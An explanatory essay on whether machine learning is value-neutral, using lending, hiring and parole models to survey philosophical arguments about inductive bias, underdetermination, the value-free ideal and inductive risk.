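# Why machine learning is not value-neutral

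## What a model learns from data, and three meanings of "value-neutral"

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from recorded examples. The programmer chooses a learning method that finds a pattern in the examples, rather than writing out every rule. The resulting program, called a *model*, produces an output for each new case. Banks use models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort résumés, and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend. Chatbots are built the same way, from examples of text.

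People disagree about whether this process is value-neutral. Some hold that a model only captures regularities in data, and that any good or harm comes from elsewhere. Others hold that applying past patterns to new people always involves some judgement about what matters and whose losses count, and that it can perpetuate old inequities or create new ones. Part of the disagreement is about the word itself, because "neutral" covers several different claims. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model learns.

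### A lender and its past loans

A lender might have records of 10,000 old loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the *training data*. The first four items are *features*, the information the model uses as input. Whether the borrower repaid is the *label*, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The label may differ from what the lender cares about, which could be profit, or repayment without hardship. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning.

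A simple model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and converts the sum into a probability of default, *p*, between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + …))

The weights start out arbitrary and the predictions poor. *Fitting* the model means changing the weights until the predictions improve. The *loss function*, a formula that scores the model's errors, defines what counts as improvement. A common loss function assigns a penalty of −ln(*p*) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) for a borrower who repaid, where *p* is the predicted probability of default. For a borrower who repaid, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model predicted a 10% chance of default and about 2.30 if it predicted 90%. The computer averages the penalties over all the loans, shifts the weights in whatever direction lowers the average, and repeats until the average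 stops falling. A lender that feared defaults more than lost customers could multiply the penalty for a missed default by five, and the same records would yield different weights.

The lender already knows how its old loans turned out, so the model is useful only if it *generalises*, meaning it predicts well for new applicants. To check this, the lender can fit the model on 8,000 loans and compare its predictions with what happened on the other 2,000. A model with enough weights could reproduce the 8,000 outcomes perfectly and still do badly on the rest. The check works only if next year's applicants resemble past ones.

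To turn a probability into a decision, the lender needs a *threshold*, the estimated chance of default above which it refuses a loan. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% avoids more defaults but also turns away more people who would have repaid, and the records do not determine which threshold is right.

### Two things called bias

Suppose the records include many borrowers who earn 20,000 a year and many who earn 40,000, but nobody in between. The model must score an applicant who earns 30,000. A method that favours smooth trends will place her risk between those of the two groups, while a method that copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower may give her a quite different score. Both methods fit every record. A learning method's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that lead it to one generalisation rather than others that fit the data equally well. Every method that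 goes beyond its examples has an inductive bias, and the term does not imply prejudice.

*Social bias* is a systematic disadvantage to a social group in a model's outputs or in human decisions. A loan officer who marks down applicants from one ethnic group shows social bias, and so does a model that has learned this habit from the officer's records.

Confusing inductive bias with discrimination weakens arguments on both sides. "All learning is biased" is true of inductive bias, but it doesn't show that any model discriminates. If an engineer hears that a lending model is biased against women and replies that every model has a bias, the reply doesn't address the complaint. Data alone do not settle how to generalise, which raises the separate question of whether an inductive bias can itself rest on values.

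### Three claims to neutrality

Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* quotes the historian Robert Proctor, who wrote that value-freedom "has meant different things to different people at different times." People who call machine learning value-neutral may be making any of at least three claims, and a good objection to one may not refute another.

The *tool claim* holds that a model is an instrument whose good or harm lies entirely in its use. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) lists neutrality among the pervasive but contested ideologies that shape how engineers think about AI. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the claim its best-known recent defence in 2014. For Pitt, a value is an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs that motivates action, and only people endorse anything. Critics often cite the low bridges of the New York planner Robert Moses, which he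 allegedly designed to keep Black bus passengers away from public parks (historians dispute the story). On Pitt's account, the story is evidence only of Moses's values, because bridges have none. The same defence can be made of the lender's model. A bank could use its scores to refuse struggling applicants, and a charity could use the same model, with identical weights, to find people who need debt advice. The tool claim also keeps the blame on people, which critics of the bank might well want.

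Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, reply that Pitt takes the claim too literally, since nobody in the debate thinks that values are physically inside the steel. The claim worth debating is that a design, taken alone, gives no reason to expect its effects to favour or harm any value. That claim can be false, because some designs do make certain effects likely. Swoboda and Lauwaert add that AI systems must rank options to choose between them, and that values provide such rankings on Pitt's own definition. But they restrict this second argument to artificial agents, systems that pursue goals without a person supervising each step, and they accept that people usually mediate the moral effects of other models. The lender's model outputs a number and the lender decides whether to refuse the applicant, so for models like it the question about likely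 effects matters more. Two kinds of evidence bear on that question: features that stand in for race or sex after a developer has deleted both, and predictions that change the data from which later models learn.

According to the *facts claim*, the data are facts and the mathematics only summarizes them. Before questioning the intuition behind this claim, Big Questions Online's *What Role Do Values Play in Scientific Inquiry?* (2017) points out that water boils at 100°C whatever anyone feels about it, and that the procedures for finding this out are open to everybody. Likewise, a borrower either repaid or did not. A generous engineer and a bigoted one who use the same records and the same formula will get the same weights. Unlike a loan officer's judgement, the formula's output cannot vary with the applicant's accent or the time of day unless someone has made those things features.

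This is correct about the arithmetic, but the two engineers agree only once somebody has chosen the features, the label, the loss function and the learning method. The serious objections therefore concern those choices and the records themselves, which may accurately reflect past discrimination. For example, a model that learns from what people have written learns their stereotypes along with their grammar.

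The more careful *epistemic claim* is that building a model involves many choices, but these can in principle rest on *epistemic values* alone. Epistemic values are standards that people generally take to serve truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Moral, social, political and practical considerations are *non-epistemic values*, and a choice is *value-laden* if it rests on them at least in part. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, describe two classic defences of keeping science free of non-epistemic values. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that only epistemic values should play a role in science. Richard Jeffrey had argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and pass these on to whoever must decide. Jeffrey's proposal fits the lending example, where the modeller reports an 18% chance of default and the lender,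 whose interests are obvious, decides what to do about it.

Because the epistemic claim is qualified by "in principle", proof that actual developers were pursuing money or prestige does not refute it. Other developers might have made the same choices for better reasons. Defining the issue narrowly also excludes some objections. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) limit it to whether people use ethical, social or political values to make scientific decisions, so an ethics board that forbids a cruel experiment is not a counterexample to value-neutrality. They still deny that machine learning benchmarks, the standard datasets and metrics researchers use to compare models, can be value-neutral. They argue that "intelligence" is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and praises, so deciding which tasks count as signs of it means deciding which abilities matter. In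 their view, a technical definition does not remove that decision, because someone still has to choose the tasks and say what makes a measurement valid. "Creditworthy" looks like another thick concept, and even if the lender replaces it with "repaid in full within five years", someone has to choose the five-year period.

The older challenge to the epistemic claim is the argument from *inductive risk*, the chance that a conclusion drawn from data is wrong and the mistake affects someone. If evidence never makes a conclusion certain, deciding how much evidence is enough seems to require judging how bad each kind of mistake would be.

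### Influence, justification and injustice

Critics of neutrality also conflate different claims. "Machine learning is value-laden" can mean that values influenced the making of a model, that justifying its design requires appeal to non-epistemic values, or that its effects are unjust. Ward helps separate these claims in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* by distinguishing four ways a choice can involve values: values can justify the choice, they can motivate the person who makes it, the fact that someone holds them can cause it, or the choice can help or harm something of value.

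The lender's case shows that one thesis can hold without another. Suppose an engineer picks a small, simple model because her manager wants to save money on computers. A practical value has then influenced the design. But if that model also predicts best on the 2,000 loans set aside for checking, she can defend it on epistemic grounds alone, so values can influence a choice without being needed to justify it. Defending a threshold of 20% over 10% does require a value judgement, because the lender must weigh its losses against the interests of people it would wrongly refuse. The threshold it chooses may still be fair, so the need for a value judgement is not evidence of injustice.

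An injustice can occur without a bad motive. An engineer who cares only about accuracy can produce a model that shuts a whole neighbourhood out of credit. Ward notes that many scientific choices affect goods in the world even though the people making them don't have those goods in mind, and Ratti and Russo argue more generally that methods promote some values at the expense of others whether or not scientists intend it. But an effect on something valuable is not by itself an injustice. We can measure whether fewer people on a street can borrow, but we need a moral argument to conclude that the lender wrongs them.

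These distinctions help in assessing a defence of neutrality that Gregor Betz proposed in 2013. He suggested that a scientist who faces several options of equal epistemic merit could simply roll a die. Suppose that two lending models are equally accurate but refuse different people, and the engineer flips a coin between them. By Ward's analysis, the coin flip removes values from her motives for choosing one model over the other. The choice still has effects, since one set of applicants goes without loans. She avoids appealing to values to justify the choice only because she has given up on justifying it, so she has no reason to offer the people she refused. P. D. Magnus objects that the decision to flip a coin is itself practical and value-driven. Ward allows that this may be so but asks, rightly it seems, for a further argument that a choice inherits its values from the procedure behind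 it.

In an earlier article, Ward applies the distinction to the argument from inductive risk, which makes most sense as a claim about what it takes to justify a choice. Evidence about developers' motives can therefore neither prove nor refute the argument.

### Who holds that machine learning is neutral

A substantial minority of the public has believed, in some form, that computer programs can be neutral. In Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), 58% of Americans said that programs will always reflect the biases of their designers, while 40% thought programs could make decisions free from human bias. Half of those aged 18 to 29 thought this was possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. The survey covered 4,594 adults and had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms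 shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*.

Respondents took both positions. A woman of 65 called résumé-screening software "a non-partial means of evaluating applicants", which is close to the facts claim. A man of 80 objected that "someone has made a decision about the relevance of certain data". Pew also asked about an automated finance score that, much like the lender's model, draws on many kinds of personal data. Of those surveyed, 54% thought it would identify good customers effectively, but only 32% thought it fair to consumers. That gap was by far the widest among the survey's four systems, which suggests that many people already distinguish between whether a pattern holds and whether a business may act on it. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to call the finance score fair (45% and 47%, against 25%), but Black respondents were the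 most likely to call a parole score unfair.

Popular Science's *Algorithms aren't all created equal* criticized the poll for not distinguishing rules that people write from black-box algorithms. The headline question also asked only about designers' biases, so a respondent who trusted the designers but distrusted the records had no good answer.

In a newer survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about generative AI, which produces text and images. About 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", which resembles the tool claim, and a third disagreed. About 65% of the same sample agreed that the systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, which seems inconsistent with treating them as mere tools. The survey did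 not repeat Pew's question, so the two surveys cannot show a trend. Such answers may also be unstable. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Professor Stoeckel reports that AI decisions can look better to people once they compare them with human ones, even if the system still contains biases.

The view is harder to document among researchers because few defend it in print. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) instead examines which values influential papers promote. It covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started from seven ethical principles and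 user rights, added other values as they found them, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed moderately on which values a paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and substantially on whether it discussed possible harms (0.79).

Performance appeared most often, in 96% of papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About 68% mentioned no social need or impact, and 4% argued rigorously for a link between their work and a social need. Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention potential harms, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

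Birhane and colleagues conclude that the discipline is not value-neutral. Their counts alone do not refute the epistemic claim, because the study counts any desirable property as a value, and performance and generalisation seem to be epistemic values, which are compatible with that claim. The conclusion depends mainly on a further argument about how researchers define these words. "Performance", for example, normally means the share of correct predictions, with every case counted equally. If 95% of a lender's applicants belong to one group, and its model is right about 92% of them but only 60% of everyone else, overall accuracy is still above 90%. A small group therefore has little effect on which model scores best, and researchers could reasonably have chosen another measure. The study also found that the share of papers with corporate authors rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018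 and 2019. This is consistent with commercial influence on what the field values, but does not demonstrate it.

Authors may also leave out harm because they believe their work is neutral, because they lack space, or because reviewers did not ask. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, before NeurIPS began to require statements of broader impact, so the 98% describes papers of that period, not those of 2026. Later work has extended the method more than it has repeated the study. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a scheme of values to abstracts from different years, and leaves introductions and full papers for future research. *Research Borderlands* (2025) uses a custom lexicon to track ten values, including societal implications. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic annotation, and found that it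 favoured values that are easy to identify and missed those that authors express more subtly.

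## Data alone do not settle how to generalise

Suppose an employer trains a model on records of 2,000 people it hired. Two of the features are a person's total years of experience and their years of continuous work up to the application. The label is whether their first annual review was good. Nobody in these records had taken a career break, so the two features are always equal. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone with at least five years of experience got a good review and everyone with less got a poor one.

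Two rules fit the records perfectly. The employer recommends applicants with at least five years of total experience under the first rule, and those with at least five unbroken years immediately before applying under the second. Suppose a woman applies after working for seven years, taking a year of parental leave, and returning to work for a year. She passes under the first rule because she has eight years of experience, but fails under the second because she has worked only one year since her leave. The records contain nobody like her. Another 20,000 records of people without career breaks would not help to choose between the rules, since both would fit those too.

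The same thing happens in a model that weights its features and adds them up. Let the pass mark be 5, and let

score = *a* × total years + *b* × unbroken years

The two features are equal for every past employee, so the weights affect the score only through their sum, *a* + *b*. Each of the 2,000 people therefore gets the same score under the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), and a loss function computed from those scores has the same value for all three pairs. But the new applicant's scores under the three pairs are 8, 1 and 22.

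The computer will still return one pair of weights. If both start at zero, training changes them by equal amounts, because the features are identical, and they end up at (½, ½). The applicant then scores 4.5 and narrowly fails. Unequal starting weights could have let her pass. Engineers who want a simple model often add a penalty for large weights, such as *a*² + *b*², and the even split also minimises that penalty. Others take simplicity to mean using fewer features, so they must choose which of the two to drop.

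### The argument from underdetermination

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that gaps like this make machine learning value-laden even in principle. She sets aside unjust data and engineers under commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free algorithm. Her claim covers systems that use real data and affect people, and she leaves out algorithms that someone might imagine running on fictitious data. The argument has three main premises:

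1. Any finite set of data fits many different generalisations.
2. Choosing one of them requires assumptions that the data do not supply.
3. Nobody can keep the choice of these assumptions free of social, ethical and political values.

Philosophers call the first premise *underdetermination*. The gap in the hiring records is a mild case, because the employer could look for records of people who had taken leave. Johnson makes the stronger claim that, whatever records the employer adds, different rules will give the same results for everyone on file but different results for someone new. For example, a rule that recommends experienced applicants until the end of this year and inexperienced ones afterwards fits every record so far.

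The employer cannot choose a hiring rule just by assuming that the future will resemble the past. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption. There is no contradiction in the world changing tomorrow, and anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far has already assumed the conclusion. Hume thought that people make the assumption by natural instinct. Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1950s that it is also too vague to select a rule, since the future will resemble the past in some way whichever hiring rule turns out to hold next year.

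Johnson calls the assumptions that fill the gap between data and generalisation "canons of inductive inference". In machine learning they include the type of model, the loss function and any constraints on the weights, so they cover what engineers call inductive bias. She rejects the idea that an investigator could do without them. The philosopher Louise Antony calls that idea "Dragnet objectivity", after the television series *Dragnet*, whose detective wanted just the facts. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) similarly rejects a "theory-free ideal", arguing that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before any inference can start. Few people seriously dispute this.

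Defenders of neutrality therefore accept that scientists need canons, but try to restrict which ones they use. According to the *value-free ideal*, scientists should rely only on epistemic values when they draw conclusions from evidence, although other values may decide what they study. The usual starting point is Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* notes that later writers added others, such as testability and symmetry. The ideal is close to what the previous section called the epistemic claim, and the third premise directly contradicts it. Philosophers generally treated the ideal as obsolete for about thirty years, but Sikorski reports that several have recently begun to view it more favourably. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, concludes that it is very hard to maintain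 in its traditional form.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A result that David Wolpert proved in 1996 seems to make underdetermination mathematically exact. In a simple form, it concerns a finite set of possible cases and a set of *r* possible labels. A "world" is any function *f* that gives each case one label. Fix a training set *d* that contains the correct labels for some of the cases, and let err(*A*, *f*) be the share of the remaining cases that a learning method *A* gets wrong if *f* is the true world. Then for every learning method *A*,

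average of err(*A*, *f*) over all worlds *f* that agree with *d* = 1 − 1/*r*

where every world counts equally. With two labels, the average error is one half, which is what an engineer could achieve by flipping a coin.

To prove this, consider any case outside the training set. Each of the *r* possible labels is correct for that case in equally many of the worlds that agree with the training data, so any prediction about it is wrong in a share 1 − 1/*r* of those worlds. For example, suppose that three kinds of applicant are missing from the employer's records and that each kind is either "good" or "poor". There are then eight possible worlds. Any set of three predictions is entirely right in one world, right about two kinds in three worlds, right about one kind in three worlds, and entirely wrong in one, which makes 12 correct predictions out of 24. A method that found the pattern in the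 records and then predicted the reverse would do equally well.

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) uses the theorem to argue that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing between theories. If we assume nothing about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no grounds for favouring one hypothesis over another. An appeal to simplicity or another traditional virtue would then need a justification that does not rest on accuracy, and Dotan doubts that anyone can give a purely epistemic one. She therefore sees non-epistemic values as the natural basis for the choice. Because the theorem holds for any subject matter, she hopes to escape the objection that such arguments depend on human limitations or hand-picked examples.

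The problem with counting every world equally is that it makes the label of each unseen applicant an independent coin flip. However many experienced people did well in the past, the next one would still have a 50% chance of a good review. In *Values in Machine Learning* (substantially revised in December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg calls this a question-begging assumption of complete randomness. Equal weighting also gives different chances depending on how someone describes the problem. With the labels "good" and "poor", an unseen applicant has a 50% chance of a poor review. If the employer splits "good" into three grades, the chance falls to 25%, though nothing about the applicants has changed. In *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) also deny that no-free-lunch theorems make all hypotheses equal in average expected error.

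Sterkenburg relies on a version without the averaging, in which for any learning method there is some possible situation where it will very probably do badly. This is enough for the second premise, since it rules out a method that succeeds everywhere without assumptions. But it doesn't establish Dotan's conclusion. An engineer can choose assumptions because she thinks they are likely to be accurate for her problem, without appealing to any general virtue. Moral values wouldn't help with prediction in the world of coin flips either, where a rule chosen because it is kind to parents would be right half the time, like every other rule. Its kindness might be a reason to use it, but not to believe its predictions.

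### Longino's case against a separate list of epistemic values

For the third premise, Johnson relies mainly on Helen Longino, a philosopher of science who in the mid-1990s set Kuhn's list beside one drawn from feminist scholarship. Longino's alternatives include novelty, applicability to human needs, diffusion of power and "ontological heterogeneity", which means recognising several kinds of thing where a simpler theory would have one. Some items on the two lists conflict. Kuhn's consistency favours theories that agree with accepted ones, while novelty favours theories that depart from them. Longino argues that when a field's accepted theories have overlooked women, preferring consistency helps keep them overlooked.

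Johnson finds two arguments here. One, the *justification* version, concerns how to defend choosing one list over the other. For example, an engineer might have to choose between a parametric model, whose form she fixes in advance (a straight line, say), and a non-parametric one, whose form can become more complicated as data accumulate. She picks the first because it is simpler. If asked why simplicity matters more than flexibility here, she will probably mention the program's purpose and where people will use it, which are partly social matters. If she cites only other epistemic values, she can expect the same question about them, and the justification will never end unless she appeals to social values.

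The *constitutive* version applies even to an engineer who never thinks about society, because what counts as simple or consistent depends on the world in which she applies the standard, and injustice has helped to shape that world. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have. Many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. On Johnson's reading, the researchers preferred a simple account with one kind of patient, and in a society that treats men as the standard case, that patient was male. She compares simplicity in such a setting with a postcode that indicates race, because both look innocuous but carry something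 else with them.

The Ambien case is weaker support than it first appears. Recommending the same dose for men and women was simple, but it rested on a false assumption about how women's bodies process the drug, and researchers found the error by measuring. A defender of the value-free ideal can therefore call it a failure of accuracy and keep the distinction between epistemic and other values. The case does show how easily people overlook an assumption that matches their idea of a typical person. Similarly, an engineer who has never had a career break may not notice that "years employed without a gap" and "total experience" differ.

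The justification version also has a gap. If the engineer's reasons run out, it follows that she cannot justify her standards completely, but not that she has been relying on moral or political ones. Johnson acknowledges in a footnote that the decisive step would be to show that only non-epistemic values can end the regress. She suggests that justification has to stop somewhere and that where to stop is a pragmatic decision. That is plausible, but stopping because the work has to get done is very different from relying on a view about gender or power.

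### When the past was unjust

The employer might try to choose between the two rules by collecting records of people who had taken leave. But if its managers used to give returning parents dull assignments and poor reviews, the new data will favour the rule about unbroken years, and using that rule would continue the managers' treatment of those parents.

Johnson describes this as a dilemma, because programs that rely on the patterns of an unjust society will inherit its injustice, while programs that abandon those patterns will predict that society less well. She concludes that anyone who adopts machine learning in such a setting commits to either inheriting the patterns or giving them up. In the hiring case, the future also depends partly on the employer. Its old records will stay accurate if it changes nothing, but they will become misleading if it changes how managers treat returning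 parents. Relying on them is therefore reasonable only while the employer leaves the unfair practice alone.

Emanuele Ratti, in the 2026 chapter *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, thinks the ethics of machine learning has paid too little attention to the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones. The assumption does no harm in genomics, where biologists train models to find the places on DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, and have every reason to expect new sites to resemble old ones. But predicting what a person will do from what similar people did leaves out her plans and any regrets about her past. Ratti argues that this erodes people's freedom to an open future, and that anyone who wants to promote that freedom should not use machine learning for certain decisions at all. Choosing better features or a fairer measure of error would not meet this objection.

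The argument seems to conflate a forecast with a verdict. A predicted 70% chance of a good review does not determine what someone will do, or imply that she ought to do what others did. The employer could also ask applicants about their plans and use the answers as features. Ratti's worry is stronger when an institution acts on the forecast in a way that prevents the alternative, as when an employer never hires returning parents and so never learns how they would have done.

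None of this quite establishes the third premise. A defender of the value-free ideal can agree that moral considerations should decide whether to use a model, but still hold that "what review will she get from the present managers?" is a factual question. On this view, whether an employer may act on an accurate answer is a separate moral issue.

### An epistemic defence of learning methods

Sterkenburg accepts that data underdetermine what an algorithm should conclude, but he objects to inferring from this that social values are involved. He concentrates on the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a model, and divides it into a general learning rule that engineers can apply to any subject and assumptions about the particular domain. For each part, he asks what reasons people have for their choices, using Ward's distinction between reasons that motivate a choice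 and reasons that justify it.

Bayesian inference is the simplest case. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis *H* a prior probability, and after seeing evidence *E* changes it to

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Both hiring rules fit the reviews perfectly, so P(*E* | *H*) is 1 for each, and the records don't change their relative odds. An engineer who starts out thinking the total-experience rule is nine times as likely as its rival will still think so after 2,000 records. The formula is the general rule, and the nine-to-one odds are the domain assumption.

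Philosophers have offered several justifications for the general rule. One is that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Another is that such beliefs are less accurate than they could have been. These arguments come from foundational work in philosophy and learning theory, and engineers can rely on them whatever the politics of the place where they work. Sterkenburg grants that the arguments are controversial. Those about bets look more practical than epistemic, and those about accuracy require someone to choose how to measure it.

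Engineers more commonly use a rule called *empirical risk minimisation*: from a given class of models, choose the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Statistical learning theory supplies a guarantee for this rule. In the textbook version for a class of *N* models, the chosen model's true error rate will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the best in the class if the number of training cases *n* satisfies

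*n* ≥ (2 / ε²) × ln(2*N* / δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 8,500 cases are enough for a class of 1,000 models, while a class of a million needs about 14,000. Smaller classes need fewer cases, which is a reason other than taste to prefer them. Sterkenburg stresses that simplicity in this setting is a provable condition for a guarantee of accuracy, and does not have to count as a value in its own right.

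The guarantee has limits that matter for the woman back from leave. It holds only if the training cases and the new ones come independently from the same source. It compares the chosen model with the best in its class, which may still be poor. It also concerns only average error. If 1% of future applicants have had a career break, the two hiring rules can disagree about at most 1% of people. Their error rates therefore differ by at most one percentage point, so either rule would satisfy a guarantee with a margin of five points.

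Generalising also requires assumptions about the domain, and Sterkenburg argues that these can have epistemic motives. His example is the neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They knew that a detector for a small shape, if useful in one part of an image, is likely to be useful in another. They therefore reused the same weights across the image, which left the network fewer weights to learn and improved its chance of generalising. That step involved no opinion about society. Similarly, the hiring engineer may believe that experience builds skill and that a year of leave does not erase it. Her belief is about how people learn their jobs, and evidence could show that it is wrong.

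A sceptic can ask her for an ultimate justification of this belief, and if Hume was right she cannot give one. But moral values would not provide one either, because if they did, they would solve Hume's problem. Sterkenburg concludes that the lack of an ultimate epistemic justification does not by itself introduce non-epistemic values.

Sterkenburg makes substantial concessions. The theory requires cases to be independent and to come from one unchanging source, and he says theorists surely adopt this assumption partly because it makes the mathematics convenient. LeCun's team could not train on the plain count of mistakes, because the training procedure needs a loss function that changes smoothly with the weights, so they used squared error instead. They also had to choose starting weights and many other details. For several of these choices, the evidence did not favour any one option, and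 convenience and computing power helped to decide. The images came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and somebody had to judge that they were representative enough. The classical theory is a less reliable guide to today's much larger networks, which generalise well despite their enormous numbers of weights. Sterkenburg says he is not defending value-free machine learning, and he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the design of a learning algorithm from earlier decisions about what problem it should solve.

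### The weakest premise

The third premise is the weakest, at least in the universal form that Johnson needs. The digit reader's reused weights and the genomics models are hard to reconcile with the claim that every inductive assumption depends on social values. Sometimes the people who build a model base its assumptions on relevant facts they know.

Sikorski and Liu go further and offer Robot Scientist as an example of inference that they consider entirely free of non-epistemic values. This system, described in 2004, proposes hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values influence how it constructs and tests hypotheses. This is less convincing, because a machine that runs without supervision still follows criteria that people gave it, and automating a choice does not show why they chose those criteria.

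The premise holds in a weaker form: in practice, epistemic considerations usually narrow the options without reducing them to one. When a model sorts people, the remaining options can treat the same person differently. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives examples that involve only uncontroversial scientific standards. Everyone wants medical data to be representative and of high quality. But records from an underserved area may have many gaps, and an engineer who insists on complete records may exclude the patients who live there. Even the use of computing resources has at least three common measures. Scientists have to specify each standard and then decide how much of one to give up for another.

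Such trade-offs do not always call for moral judgement. Grote and Buchholz (2025) argue, against a widely shared view, that in certain settings the conflict between making a model accurate and making it interpretable can be resolved without appeal to non-epistemic values. But a technical preference can affect many people besides those who hold it. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) trace how deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, became dominant after one such network succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Researchers then increasingly compared methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. The computing used for landmark results had been doubling about every two years, and afterwards doubled every 3.4 months. Dotan and Milli argue that this way of judging progress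 favours the centralisation of power and does some harm to privacy and the environment. Their history is good evidence that a standard of accuracy can have political effects, but weaker evidence that researchers needed political reasons to adopt it.

One way to keep most of the value-free ideal is to move the values to an earlier stage. Parker (2023), in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science*, proposes that researchers translate a social aim into a research problem and justify their technical choices as ways of solving it. The employer could decide, on moral grounds, that parental leave must not count against anyone, and ask for the most accurate model that meets this condition. The engineer's remaining decisions could then be epistemic. This division of labour is attractive, partly because it makes the moral decision explicit, but it requires a firm boundary between setting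 the problem and solving it. Sterkenburg's study of the digit reader suggests that this boundary blurs once engineers start choosing loss functions.

"The data show it" would be a false explanation of why the woman back from leave was rejected. The employer could find out how returning parents perform, but only by hiring some or paying for records from elsewhere. Until it does, somebody has to choose between the two rules. An engineer who has good reason to think that skills survive a year's absence can choose on that basis. If she has none, she must act under uncertainty, and it becomes relevant that one mistake leaves a capable applicant without the job while the other leaves the employer with a poor hire. That consideration belongs to the argument from inductive risk, which Sterkenburg leaves unanswered and says philosophers generally consider the strongest.

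## Deciding which errors are acceptable

An employer that does not know whether skills survive a year's leave still has to accept or reject the applicant who has just returned from one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists are always in this position ("qua" means "in the capacity of"). He thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. Scientists choose their problems and bring their preferences into the laboratory, but a defender of neutrality can reply that neither fact concerns the scientific method itself. Rudner's own argument does concern method:

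1. Scientists, in their capacity as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their capacity as scientists, therefore make moral value judgements.

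Richard Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project physicists needed to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that the chain reaction would not spread uncontrollably.

Earlier philosophers had tried to protect science from politics by separating how scientists come upon an idea from how they justify it. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how they reserved justification for reason and evidence. But Rudner's argument makes a value judgement part of justification. From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas extended his argument to earlier stages of research, because scientists can also be wrong when they choose a method or interpret their data. She added that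 the public relies on what scientists tell it, so scientists have the same duty as anyone else not to be reckless or negligent about the consequences of a mistake.

### Costs in the threshold and the loss function

Suppose a court uses a model to estimate the probability *p* that a defendant will reoffend if released. The court can make two mistakes: detaining someone who would not have reoffended (a false positive) and releasing someone who does (a false negative). Call their costs C_FP and C_FN, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and releasing her has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

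*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful detention is ten times as bad, in the spirit of the old legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer, the threshold is 91%. If wrongful release is four times as bad, it is 20%. Better records can improve the estimate of *p*, but they can't show how much worse one mistake is than the other. An engineer who ignores this question and minimises the total number of errors is still treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

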